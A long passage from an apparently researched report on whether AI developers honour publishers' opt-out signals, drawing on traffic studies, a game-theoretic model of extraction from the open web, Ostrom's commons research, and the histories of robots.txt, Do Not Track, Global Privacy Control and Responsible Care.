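Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tried to measure how blocking AI crawlers affects traffic to publishers' sites. About 75 percent of the top publishers they studied blocked the crawlers, at various dates from mid-2023. Using data from before May 2024, Zhao and Berman compared publishers that had just started blocking with those that started later or never did. Weekly visits dropped by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. Some of the lost visits could have been from the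 bots themselves, so they repeated the analysis on the browsing records of a panel of American households. The drop was again about 7 percent, but the estimate was imprecise. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

The size and speed of the drop are a little surprising, since chatbots sent news sites few readers at the time. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers lost visits mainly because chatbots mentioned them less often. But publishers choose when to block, and those that blocked may have been losing readers for other reasons. The main sample also includes only 30 newspaper sites.

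Publishers can probably refuse training without losing readers, but they would probably lose readers if they punished a developer by withdrawing from its search product. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a study by Lin which found that news sites dropped in traffic rankings after blocking OpenAI's search crawler but not after blocking its training crawler.

### A free exit that few sites used

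A change at Google in 2026 made it possible to test whether publishers would withdraw from an AI product if they lost less search traffic by doing so. AI Overviews are generated answers that Google shows above its search results, with links to the pages it used. Two experiments that Liu cites found that these answers reduce clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appear. Until 2026, a site could opt out of them only by giving up some of its ordinary search traffic. The UK's competition authority ordered Google to offer another way to opt out, and on 31 August Google made a new setting available to all websites.

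| What a site can do | Does it leave AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google's crawler | Yes | Its pages disappear or lose their descriptions |
| Forbid text snippets | Yes | Its listings lose their text and attract fewer clicks |
| Refuse Google-Extended | No | None |
| Use the new setting | Yes | None, according to Google |

Liu compared about 22,000 sites whose robots.txt blocks at least one AI crawler with 180,000 sites that block none. Liu used archived results pages for 129,000 search terms, with two pages per term from before 31 August and one from after. Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for sites that still ranked in the top ten but no longer appeared as sources in the AI Overview.

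Almost no sites had left. In a separate set of records covering 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, more than 99.5 percent were still being cited a week after the setting opened. By mid-November the share of uncited sites had not risen. Liu also tracked each site on the same search terms before and after the change. Sites that block Google-Extended initially appeared as sources 43 percent of the time, and that rate rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that block nothing. The small rise may continue an earlier trend, but the rate would have fallen if many sites had left.

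Giving every observation equal weight turns the result into a fall of 2.6 points, which comes from a few huge sites. Amazon, for example, appeared much less often in September, but so did eBay, which doesn't block Google-Extended. By November Reddit had recovered fully and Amazon partly. This looks more like a change in how Google picks sources than a withdrawal.

Liu could track 423 of the larger blocking sites individually, and only Reuters disappeared completely. In November it ranked on 108 of the archived pages but appeared as a source on none of them, after appearing on half in September. Reuters has not said whether it used the setting. Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google over AI Overviews, still appeared as sources.

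Nearly two thirds of the sites that refuse Google-Extended use a ready-made Cloudflare file instead of their own rule, so blocking sites as a group may be less opposed to AI than they appear. Liu also found no detectable fall among the 3,014 publishers and news sites that wrote the rule by hand.

Eleven weeks is a short period, and owners may have been waiting for the click data they needed to decide. Google had not yet provided that data when it announced the setting in June, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. But publishers have moved faster before. Of 93 much-cited sites that block GPTBot today, about half added the block within 60 days of it becoming available.

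Google had broken no promise, so the study doesn't test whether publishers would punish a developer that broke one. It does suggest that publishers rarely withdraw from a product that brings them some readers. If one recipe site leaves, Google cites another, and the first loses its remaining clicks without making AI Overviews worse. All recipe sites might do better if they left together, so publishers also face a prisoner's dilemma.

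The right to leave may still help a publisher that is hard to replace. Liu points out that a credible threat to withdraw can win better terms even if no one carries it out. According to trade press reports from September 2026, Google has invited roughly a hundred publishers into a scheme that pays them for material its AI answers draw on. Those payments may also be one reason some publishers stayed.

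### Did a missed promise cost OpenAI anything?

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let creators say whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI promised to release it by 2025. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* reports that it had not appeared seven months after the announcement, and quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority."

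There is little sign in the news business that OpenAI found it harder to do business with rightholders afterwards, as it should have if reputation worked well. As of late 2026, the *Journal* still allows OpenAI's bots. In October 2026 OpenAI and other large companies promised to support the shared training token. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) presented the token as an instruction that developers would recognize and honor.

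Delivering a product late is less serious than training on refused work, though, and some of the damage to OpenAI would be hard to see. Rightholders may have asked for higher prices or become more willing to sue. Media Manager would also have mostly helped individual artists and writers, who have no server of their own on which to block OpenAI and who each have little that OpenAI needs. News Corp has its own servers and content OpenAI needs, but it already had a contract. By Klein and Leffler's argument, OpenAI would lose little in this case, because the people it let down had almost no future business to withhold.

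### Which developers have a reputation to lose

Customers, employees and investors could put pressure on a developer where publishers can't, but their motives are mixed. Users benefit from a better-informed chatbot. Corporate customers may care more, particularly if they fear legal trouble over a model's training data. Employees know what a company trains on, so one who objects can do more damage by revealing it than by resigning. Investors will mostly care about possible lawsuits.

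The developers with the most to lose from a bad reputation are well-known companies that run crawlers under their own names, need fresh content and want to buy licenses. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description. Liu notes that neither can offer publishers as many readers as Google does, so both have to pay for content that Google gets free. Even for them, reputation mainly protects large publishers and discourages violations that others can see. A little-known scraping company can change its name and keep scraping.

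Publishers can hardly punish Google, even though it is as well known as any developer. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. If Google trained on a site's pages despite a Google-Extended refusal, the owner could keep Google away from new pages only by blocking Googlebot and thus leaving Google Search. The publisher of the *Daily Mail* told the UK competition authority that giving up search crawling to escape AI Overviews was "not commercially viable." The new setting doesn't solve this problem, because it removes a site from AI answers but Googlebot still collects its pages.

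OpenAI may be moving toward the same position. If Lin's finding holds, news sites that block OpenAI's search crawler already lose some traffic. The more readers arrive through ChatGPT, the more a publisher would lose by blocking OpenAI over a broken promise about training.

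## What does research on shared resources add?

A publisher that lacks the means to punish any one developer can still write less for the open web or move its work behind a paywall, which hurts every developer. Fishers and herders face a similar problem when each one's catch or grazing leaves less for the rest. Research on how they cope helps explain when developers have a common interest in restraint and which institutions could protect it.

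### What developers can use up

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a forest, is hard to fence off, and what one user takes is gone for the others. Text on the open web is also hard to fence off, but a thousand developers can copy an article without using it up. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom lists knowledge as a public good, along with national defense and weather forecasts. The internet is harder to classify. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) names it as a common-pool resource, along with lakes and forests, but the 1999 version drops it from the definition.

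Developers can use up publishers' willingness to write new pages and leave them open. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, credits Hess and Ostrom with the underlying argument. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but the people who must curate, document and host it have limited time and money.

### A model of the crawlable web

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) mathematically models this problem for AI search engines, which answer questions from crawled pages. Each engine chooses an extraction rate e, the share of a page's value that it keeps without sending the publisher a visitor. This rate ranges from e = 0, an ordinary search engine that sends everyone to the source, to e = 1, an engine that answers everything itself.

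Extraction in the model differs from defection because no engine ever ignores a refusal. A publisher can always keep every engine out by closing its pages. The model is relevant to opt-outs because it describes how developers can damage a resource they all need, which could make mutual defection worse for them than mutual honoring.

A publisher of quality θ, a number between 0 and 1, compares two incomes:

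- if it stays open to crawlers: r(1 − e)θ
- if it closes: ωθ − κ

Here r is the income per unit of quality from full search traffic, ω is the income per unit from alternatives such as subscriptions and licenses, and κ is the fixed cost of closing. In Peyronnet's numerical example, r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3. If engines keep 80 percent of the value, the highest-quality publisher (θ = 1) earns 0.2 by staying open and 0.3 by closing, so it closes. A publisher of middling quality (θ = 0.5) earns 0.1 by staying open and nothing by closing, so it stays open. All publishers with θ above 0.75 close.

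Sites with the best work close first because better work earns more from subscribers, while closing costs every site the same. This fits Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that popular and reliable sites opt out more often, although those sites may simply have more staff to deal with crawlers.

In the example, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality than search does once e passes 0.4. But no publisher closes until e reaches 0.7, because below that rate the advantage is too small to cover the fixed cost. Publishers can therefore lose a lot of income before any of them leaves, so a low number of opt-outs doesn't show that extraction is harmless.

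Extraction also leaves the remaining publishers with less money for new content, and Peyronnet assumes it pushes them toward content that goes out of date sooner. Let n(e) be the rate at which publishers' income pays for new content, and λ(e) the rate at which existing content loses its value. As e rises, n falls and λ rises, and they are equal at the erosion threshold, e*. Below e*, the open web settles at a smaller but stable size, and it recovers if engines extract less. Above e*, content loses value faster than publishers can replace it, and the volume of the open web shrinks toward zero. In the example, two thirds of the maximum volume survives at e = 0.5, one third at 0.7, and nothing at about 0.74.

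### Why patient engines still take too much

Suppose m engines divide users' questions equally. Let Φ(e) be the long-run value of the open web (its surviving volume times its average quality) when engines extract at an average rate e. Φ falls as e rises and reaches zero at the threshold. An engine that extracts at rate eᵢ earns eᵢΦ(e)/m.

An engine that raises its rate a little keeps more of each page, which brings in Φ/m per unit of increase. It also raises the average rate, but only by one m-th as much. The resulting damage to the web costs this engine −eΦ′/m² per unit, where Φ′ is the slope of Φ and is negative. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

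mΦ(e) + eΦ′(e) = 0

If there is only one engine, it bears all the damage it does to the web. With m engines, each bears only 1/m of the damage it does, and its rivals bear the rest. An engine that holds back therefore bears the full loss from its restraint but gets only 1/m of the benefit.

A simple case is Φ(e) = 0.75 − e, so the threshold is 0.75 and Φ′ is −1. The condition becomes m(0.75 − e) = e, which gives e = 0.75m/(m + 1).

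| Engines (m) | Equilibrium rate (e) | Value of the open web (Φ) | Engines' combined payoff (eΦ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

Fourteen engines together earn a quarter of what one engine would earn alone. In Peyronnet's own, more complicated example, the rate rises from 0.54 with one engine to 0.62 with two and 0.72 with fifty, just below the threshold of 0.74.

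These engines are as patient as possible, since each cares only about its long-run average payoff. They overextract anyway because each chooses one permanent rate and can't respond to the others. If they could respond, the threat of retaliation might hold them to the rate a single engine would choose. In the simple case, grim trigger sustains that rate with a discount factor of at least 0.53 for two engines and 0.61 for four, provided the web adjusts fully within each period. Publishers probably react more slowly, which would make defection more tempting.

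Shortsighted engines do far more damage. An engine that optimizes only the quality of today's answers has no reason to limit extraction before the best publishers start leaving. In Peyronnet's example, seven such engines are enough to drive extraction to 1 and destroy the open web. Even patient engines can get stuck at full extraction. If four or more are all extracting everything, none gains by stopping, because none could revive the web alone.

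The engines wouldn't learn of the decline from their users in time. Peyronnet assumes that people prefer a direct answer to each question, so their measured satisfaction would be higher with more extraction at every stage of the decline. Yet the extraction rate that serves users best in the long run is no higher than the one a single patient engine would choose.

### How much depends on the assumptions

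The web can die out in this model because only search visits fund new pages, so nothing new appears when e is 1. But universities, governments and hobbyists publish for other reasons. Peyronnet cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews reduced traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. Since volunteers write Wikipedia and donors fund it, that drop doesn't necessarily reduce its new text by the same proportion. If enough people keep writing without search traffic, the open web shrinks but survives.

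The result on competition also requires a separate assumption that Φ is concave, meaning that each further unit of extraction destroys at least as much value as the one before. It also depends on users being divided equally among the engines. If one engine has most of the market, it bears most of the damage it causes, so Google may have more reason for restraint than the number of its rivals suggests. Peyronnet chose the numbers to illustrate the theorems rather than estimating them, so the threshold of 0.74 can't be used to judge how close the real web is to collapse.

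The argument is weaker for training opt-outs than for AI search, because a publisher in the model loses income only when it loses visits. An author may lose no visits when a developer trains on an old novel.

This implies that an easy, reliable opt-out would make the open web worse, because it lowers κ, which leads more of the best publishers to leave. Peyronnet acknowledges this and argues that an enforceable signal should give publishers a third choice, which is to admit crawlers in exchange for payment or citation. Paid licenses can keep publishers open, but they wouldn't end the overextraction on their own, because each engine would still gain by taking more of the value that its rivals' restraint preserves.

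Other models have less pessimistic results. Peyronnet cites one by Gans (2024) in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training on people's contributions can raise overall quality. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites a 25 percent drop in posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow within months of ChatGPT's release. It proposes that an AI company send a forum questions that its model can't answer, and that the forum publish the ones its members would like. The company gets expert answers and the forum gets activity, and neither pays the other. In simulations with real forum questions, the company got 51 to 63 percent of the benefit it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 58 to 70 percent.

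Those simulations measure the company's benefit by how unfamiliar a question is to its model and the forum's benefit by page views, so they don't show that experts would keep answering. The exchange also suits forums better than newspapers, which can't sustain themselves on interesting questions. Still, it gives a developer a selfish reason to keep its source going.

### From Hardin's pasture to Ostrom's villages

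Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* is the classic account of overuse. In it, herders share a pasture open to all. Each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so they all add animals until the pasture is ruined. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

Ostrom answered that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, while many real communities make and enforce their own. Her team screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources. Ostrom spent a long time looking for specific rules that worked everywhere, but gave up because successful communities used too many different ones. The team recorded 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who may use a resource.

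The communities watched one another and punished rule breakers, but none used a grim trigger, which would have meant abandoning the whole arrangement over one offense. People managing real resources thus seem to avoid the strategy that makes the mathematics of repeated games simplest.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people can restrain themselves without an outside enforcer. In experiments of this type, each of eight subjects received tokens every round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared one. The shared investment paid less per token as the group put more into it. In one version, the group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared investment, but in the Nash equilibrium each subject puts in 8, for a total of 64.

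Ostrom's 1998 paper summarizes the results. These are for the harder version, in which each subject had 25 tokens per round and could do more damage:

| What subjects could do | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| Invest without any contact | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
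| Agree on a plan and on their own fines | 93% |

Subjects mostly kept their promises and scolded the unknown person who hadn't, although standard theory for such a game predicts that talk makes no difference, since nobody has to keep a promise. Fines without talk did little good. Some fined subjects took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them.

The 93 percent figure is not conclusive. Six experienced groups had the chance to set their own fines, and the figure is the average for the four that did. The other two averaged only 56 percent, and their subjects broke their agreements 42 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in the groups that set fines. Groups that were more cooperative to begin with may have been more willing to set fines. But a later experiment with a more realistic computer game also found that communication helped, according to the press report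 *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

These results give some reason to take developers' public promises seriously even before anyone can enforce them. They also suggest that penalties work better when the parties have first agreed on what counts as a violation. But talk was less effective when the temptation was greater. Subjects who could talk earned nearly the maximum when they had 10 tokens each, but 62 percent of it when they had 25. The subjects also learned the group's true total after every round, while developers rarely learn what their rivals trained on.

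### Eight design principles, applied to opt-outs

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described eight features that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tend to have and failed ones tend to lack. She called them design principles, though she later wondered whether "best practices" would have been clearer. The table applies them to content-use signals as of late 2026, and its ratings are rough judgments.

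| Principle | Content-use signals | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Anyone can start a crawler, and copies of refused pages circulate in archives | Absent |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Each site sets its own rules, but only some developers pay for what they take | Partly met |
| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | Developers and publishers take part in the IETF's work, but few individual artists do, and platforms set many opt-outs by default | Partly met |
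| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Server logs reveal fetching by named crawlers, but outsiders can't see training | Partly met |
| 5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repetition or gravity | Publishers block or sue as they see fit, with no agreed scale | Absent |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Cloudflare and Perplexity argued in public statements, and courts are slow and expensive | Absent |
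| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | Companies and standards bodies write the formats freely, and EU law recognizes reservations of rights | Met |
| 8. Several connected layers of governance for large systems | Site rules, common formats and the EU code of practice exist, but nothing carries a site's complaint from one layer to the next | Partly met |

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked how well the principles hold up. They coded 91 studies and found moderate support on average, with most of the criticism coming from theoretical papers rather than fieldwork. They also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully:

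| Feature | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

The totals differ because many case studies don't mention every feature. The cases aren't a random sample, and a researcher who knows that a fishery survived may look harder for reasons. So the table can't prove that adding a missing feature would rescue a failing arrangement, but it does suggest which gaps should most worry supporters of opt-outs. Communities without clear boundaries around users almost always failed, and a web that any crawler can enter has no such boundaries.

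Judging by the figures on monitoring, it also matters whom the monitors work for. Much of the public evidence about crawlers comes from TollBit and Cloudflare, which work for publishers, so developers can easily dismiss their counts.

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) recommends that sanctions take intent and harm into account. A developer whose crawler misread robots.txt because of a bug would get a milder response than one that disguised its crawler. Publishers can hardly apply this distinction consistently when each decides alone whether to block a crawler.

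### Where the comparison breaks down

People who overfish a village's waters go hungry themselves, but when AI developers ignore opt-outs, publishers suffer most of the harm. An objection by Singleton and Taylor, reported by Cox and colleagues, therefore applies fully here. They argue that Ostrom's successful cases worked because each involved a "community of mutually vulnerable actors." Without mutual vulnerability, Ostrom's eight principles may describe what cooperative communities do rather than what makes them cooperate.

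Work on knowledge commons answers only part of this objection. It shows that people can deplete a text resource by exhausting its maintainers, but it gives developers no reason to care, because someone else bears the burden of maintenance. Peyronnet's model supplies a reason, but only for developers that need a steady flow of new pages and expect to still be operating when that flow weakens.

Developers that also publish content are more vulnerable to one another. Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so each has content the other might want to train on. That gives both a stake in a general norm of honoring refusals. However, both could use their wealth to protect their own sites with technical barriers and lawsuits while ignoring the refusals of small publishers.

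Size and inequality cause further trouble. Most of the communities Ostrom studied were small or medium-sized, and their members had known each other for years. Cox and colleagues did not formally analyze systems larger than a community, though they think it plausible that fair cost-sharing, participation, dispute resolution and layered governance would help there too. They also cite evidence that cooperation weakens when users depend less on the shared resource, for instance after they gain access to outside markets. Developers with their own social networks or video sites similarly depend less on the shared resource.

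Open entry is probably the hardest problem to fix. Cox and colleagues quote a study of village fisheries that limited the catch mainly by keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds. A publisher can block unknown crawlers from its server, but then it is restricting access to its own pages rather than governing a shared resource.

Garrido-Merchán argues that communities can govern AI resources in common, and gives data trusts, data cooperatives and jointly built open models as examples. These have boundaries because people join them deliberately and an organization controls access, but most web publishers have never joined one. The examples show that Ostrom's principles can work for data that a group has pooled, but provide little evidence about data that strangers collect from public websites.

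### What happened to CC signals

Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose free licenses cover tens of billions of works, has tried to bring the idea of a commons to AI training. In June 2025 it introduced CC signals, a way for the steward of a collection to state how AI developers should use it. According to its *CC Signals* (2025), the aim was to promote reciprocity, recognition and sustainability. A signal could, for example, ask a developer to credit its sources.

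CC signals build on the IETF's opt-out format. In a message to the group behind TDMRep, Le Meur (2026) quotes Creative Commons as saying that they add to the opt-out "an exception that encourages reciprocity." A steward can refuse training in general but allow it for developers that give something back. This is close to the third choice Peyronnet proposes. It could also make honoring the signals more attractive, because a developer could obtain the content by meeting a condition instead of doing without it.

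The original plan relied on shared norms to make developers respond, but by April 2026 Creative Commons had concluded that norms were not enough. *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports consistent feedback from the Creative Commons community that "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power." The people who gave this feedback wanted the signals to work, and many of them know from the licenses how much norms can achieve. Their feedback is still weaker evidence than a count of violations would be, because it came from consultations rather than a trial in which developers saw and ignored the signals.

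Creative Commons also describes what people do when they don't trust developers to hold back. News publishers block bots, which hampers archives. The social network X charges for bulk access, which shuts out researchers. Some open-access publishers recommend licenses that forbid adaptations. Each measure protects the content's owner but leaves less for people who did no harm. Unlike the grass in Hardin's pasture, the content survives, but owners increasingly restrict access to it.

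In May 2026 the organization announced that it would start treating attribution as a requirement instead of a preference. It also began developing a legal tool that would let libraries, archives and other stewards set terms for bulk users of their collections while exempting uses in the public interest. Pilots are planned within the year. The organization has also proposed additions to the IETF vocabulary to protect public-interest uses from broad opt-outs. The legal tool would supply some of the boundaries that robots.txt lacks, but it is meant for organized collections rather than individual artists.

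## How did earlier voluntary signals and codes fare?

Creative Commons gave up on norms alone after consultations, without a trial, but other industries have tried similar schemes. Search engines honored robots.txt for decades. Advertising companies mostly ignored Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user, and comply only partly with its successor, Global Privacy Control, although California law makes it binding. Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, their industry's voluntary code, cut pollution no faster than companies that stayed out.

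| Scheme | Who gained from compliance | Who could see violations | What a violator lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt among search engines, from 1994 | Websites and search engines | The website, in its server log | Access to the site | Search engines mostly complied |
| Do Not Track, 2009–2019 | Users | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Most companies ignored it, and browsers began to drop it |
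| Global Privacy Control, binding in California since 2021 | Users | Researchers and regulators, in part | A few million dollars at most, in a handful of cases | Partial compliance |
| Responsible Care, from the late 1980s | The public, and the industry's image | Anyone who studied official emissions data | Nothing, since no member was ever expelled | Members improved no faster than others |

### Robots.txt among search engines

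Martijn Koster created robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website's server. Search engines adopted it, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). But 25 years later, robots.txt was still not an official internet standard, and developers had interpreted it in somewhat different ways.

Hardie (2024), in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, explains why robots.txt worked for so long. Sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent, and search engines needed pages to index, so each side had an interest in the other's success. A site could also retaliate against a crawler by blocking its network addresses or feeding it garbage. Hardie draws on his experience leading a working group of NASA's webmasters in the mid-1990s, but he did not measure compliance.

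Hardie adds that a crawler that took confidential information might have had to answer to regulators. But of the three laws he names, the EU's privacy law dates only from 2016 and California's from 2018. For most of the period, sites depended mainly on the exchange and on their own ability to block crawlers.

Search engines also had little to gain by cheating. Site owners wanted their good pages to appear in search results, so they had the most reason to block crawlers from pages that searchers didn't need. In the developers' game, a gain that small would put T barely above R. If T were 10.5 instead of 16, with the other payoffs unchanged, the discount factor needed for honoring would drop from 0.6 to about 0.11.

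Another early signal, the metadata in which site owners described their pages, failed because they gained by lying. Many added popular but irrelevant terms to attract visitors, so search engines stopped using the descriptions and indexed the pages' full text instead. Site owners had no such reason to post a false refusal in robots.txt, because refusing crawlers reduced their traffic.

The main exception concerns how crawled pages are used. Hardie points out that Google trained AI models on pages it had crawled for search, so sites that had agreed to be used for search were also used for AI training. This broke no robots.txt rule. Even after Google introduced Google-Extended, it kept using search data for AI-generated search answers for at least a while.

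Hardie also repeated reports that Anthropic's ClaudeBot ignored robots.txt and changed IP addresses too often for sites to block it. A test by Liu and colleagues that began the same month found that Anthropic's training crawler obeyed robots.txt. The reports may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have changed its crawler.

### Do Not Track

In 2007 consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission for a national Do Not Track list, modeled on the one that lets people refuse telemarketing calls. The commission recommended a browser setting in 2010, as *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026) recounts. When the setting is on, the browser adds `DNT: 1` to each request. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added support in early 2011, and Google did in November 2012.

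A company that honored the Do Not Track signal gave up data that helped it sell advertising and got nothing from the user in return. Users could see which cookies a site set but not what happened to their data afterwards. The signal also had no agreed meaning. The World Wide Web Consortium's final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking but doesn't say what a recipient must do to comply.

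At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade associations, agreed that its members would honor the Do Not Track signal as long as it wasn't a default setting, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. On 31 May, the alliance objected to Microsoft's decision to turn the signal on by default in its next browser. Microsoft was promoting a signal that its own websites did not yet support, according to Engadget's *Microsoft sets 'do not track' as default on IE10, ruffles feathers* (2012).

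That October the alliance announced that members did not have to honor signals that browsers set automatically. The two organizations that policed its rules would not penalize anyone for ignoring such signals. "Machine-driven do not track does not represent user choice," the alliance said, as Eggerton reported in *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*. Jeff Chester, a privacy campaigner, called the announcement an attempt to strong-arm companies that cared about privacy.

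The alliance had a reasonable objection, because a signal that every copy of a browser sends is little evidence of what any one user wants. The W3C agreed, and its specification forbids general-purpose browsers from sending a preference before the user has chosen one.

But the default doesn't explain why companies also ignored signals from other browsers. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites, so a company could have disregarded the signal from Microsoft's new browser and honored it from others. Few companies promised to honor the signal from any browser. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) found the words "do not track" in only 8 percent of websites' privacy policies. Of the policies that mentioned the signal, 23 percent clearly committed to honoring it. California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but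 a site could comply by stating that it didn't respond.

Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the alliance eventually left the W3C talks. The W3C closed its working group in January 2019, citing too little use and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari a month later, according to the University of Oxford (2020), which also warned that sites could use the setting to help recognize a particular browser.

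A Berlin court later ordered LinkedIn to respect the signal. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024) describes the ruling as a likely outlier.

Do Not Track resembles the version of the developers' game in which P is 13. As long as no law followed, advertising companies as a group were better off if they all ignored the signal, so none had a reason to punish a rival for ignoring it.

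### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control works almost exactly like Do Not Track, but some states require businesses to honor it. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1` to opt the user out of the sale or sharing of personal data. Businesses covered by California's privacy law have had to comply since January 2021, and Colorado and Connecticut began requiring compliance in July 2024 and January 2025. California's law covers companies that earn at least $25 million a year and smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data.

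California's attorney general reached the first settlement in 2022, for $1.2 million with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) also lists a later settlement of $1.55 million and a 2025 sweep by three states. Disney then paid $2.75 million, the largest settlement under the law at the time, according to the audit quoted in Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

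California has also tightened its rules. Since January 2026, sites have had to confirm to users that they honored the signal, though Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many do so in a very confusing way. From 2027, every browser must offer a setting that sends the signal.

Compliance with privacy opt-outs is still poor. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from California network addresses in late 2025, first without opting out and then using several opt-out methods, including Global Privacy Control. With every method, the sites loaded only slightly less advertising material, including tracking pixels, which are tiny images that report a visit to an outside company.

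One reason is that the signal often doesn't reach advertising companies. A website is supposed to record the user's choice in a short code that these companies can read, but 82.7 percent of those in the study never received one. Websites also record the choice incorrectly. In the earlier research that Aziz and Wilson review, about half of publishers failed to set an older version of the code correctly. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 15 percent set the newer version correctly.

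Some of this advertising may be legal. A site can show an ad without selling the visitor's data, and California lets contractors process data for a site even after an opt-out. Aziz and Wilson reduced this problem by counting only known advertising companies, but they could not see what those companies did with the data. The audit that Pixel Envy quotes also found that most popular sites still track users who opt out. webXray, which produced the audit, sells its software to lawyers who look for privacy violations, so it benefits from finding many.

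The penalties are probably too rare to deter a large site. If regulators caught one violator in a hundred each year, a $1.2 million settlement would cost the average violator $12,000 a year. Even so, the law seems to have had some effect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, credits state laws with wider adoption than Do Not Track ever achieved. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

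### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The code contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets, and each company assessed its own progress.

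King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They then calculated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, so that they could compare members' progress with that of companies outside the association.

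Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. Few companies joined or left during the period, so the stricter test had little relevant data. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership.

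The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. From 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't signed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

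The companies still benefited from the code. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. That harm grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. A code can apparently protect an industry's reputation without making its members pollute less.

The association later added outside checks. In 1996 it began reviews by other chemical companies, but these did not identify violations, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor, renewed every three years.

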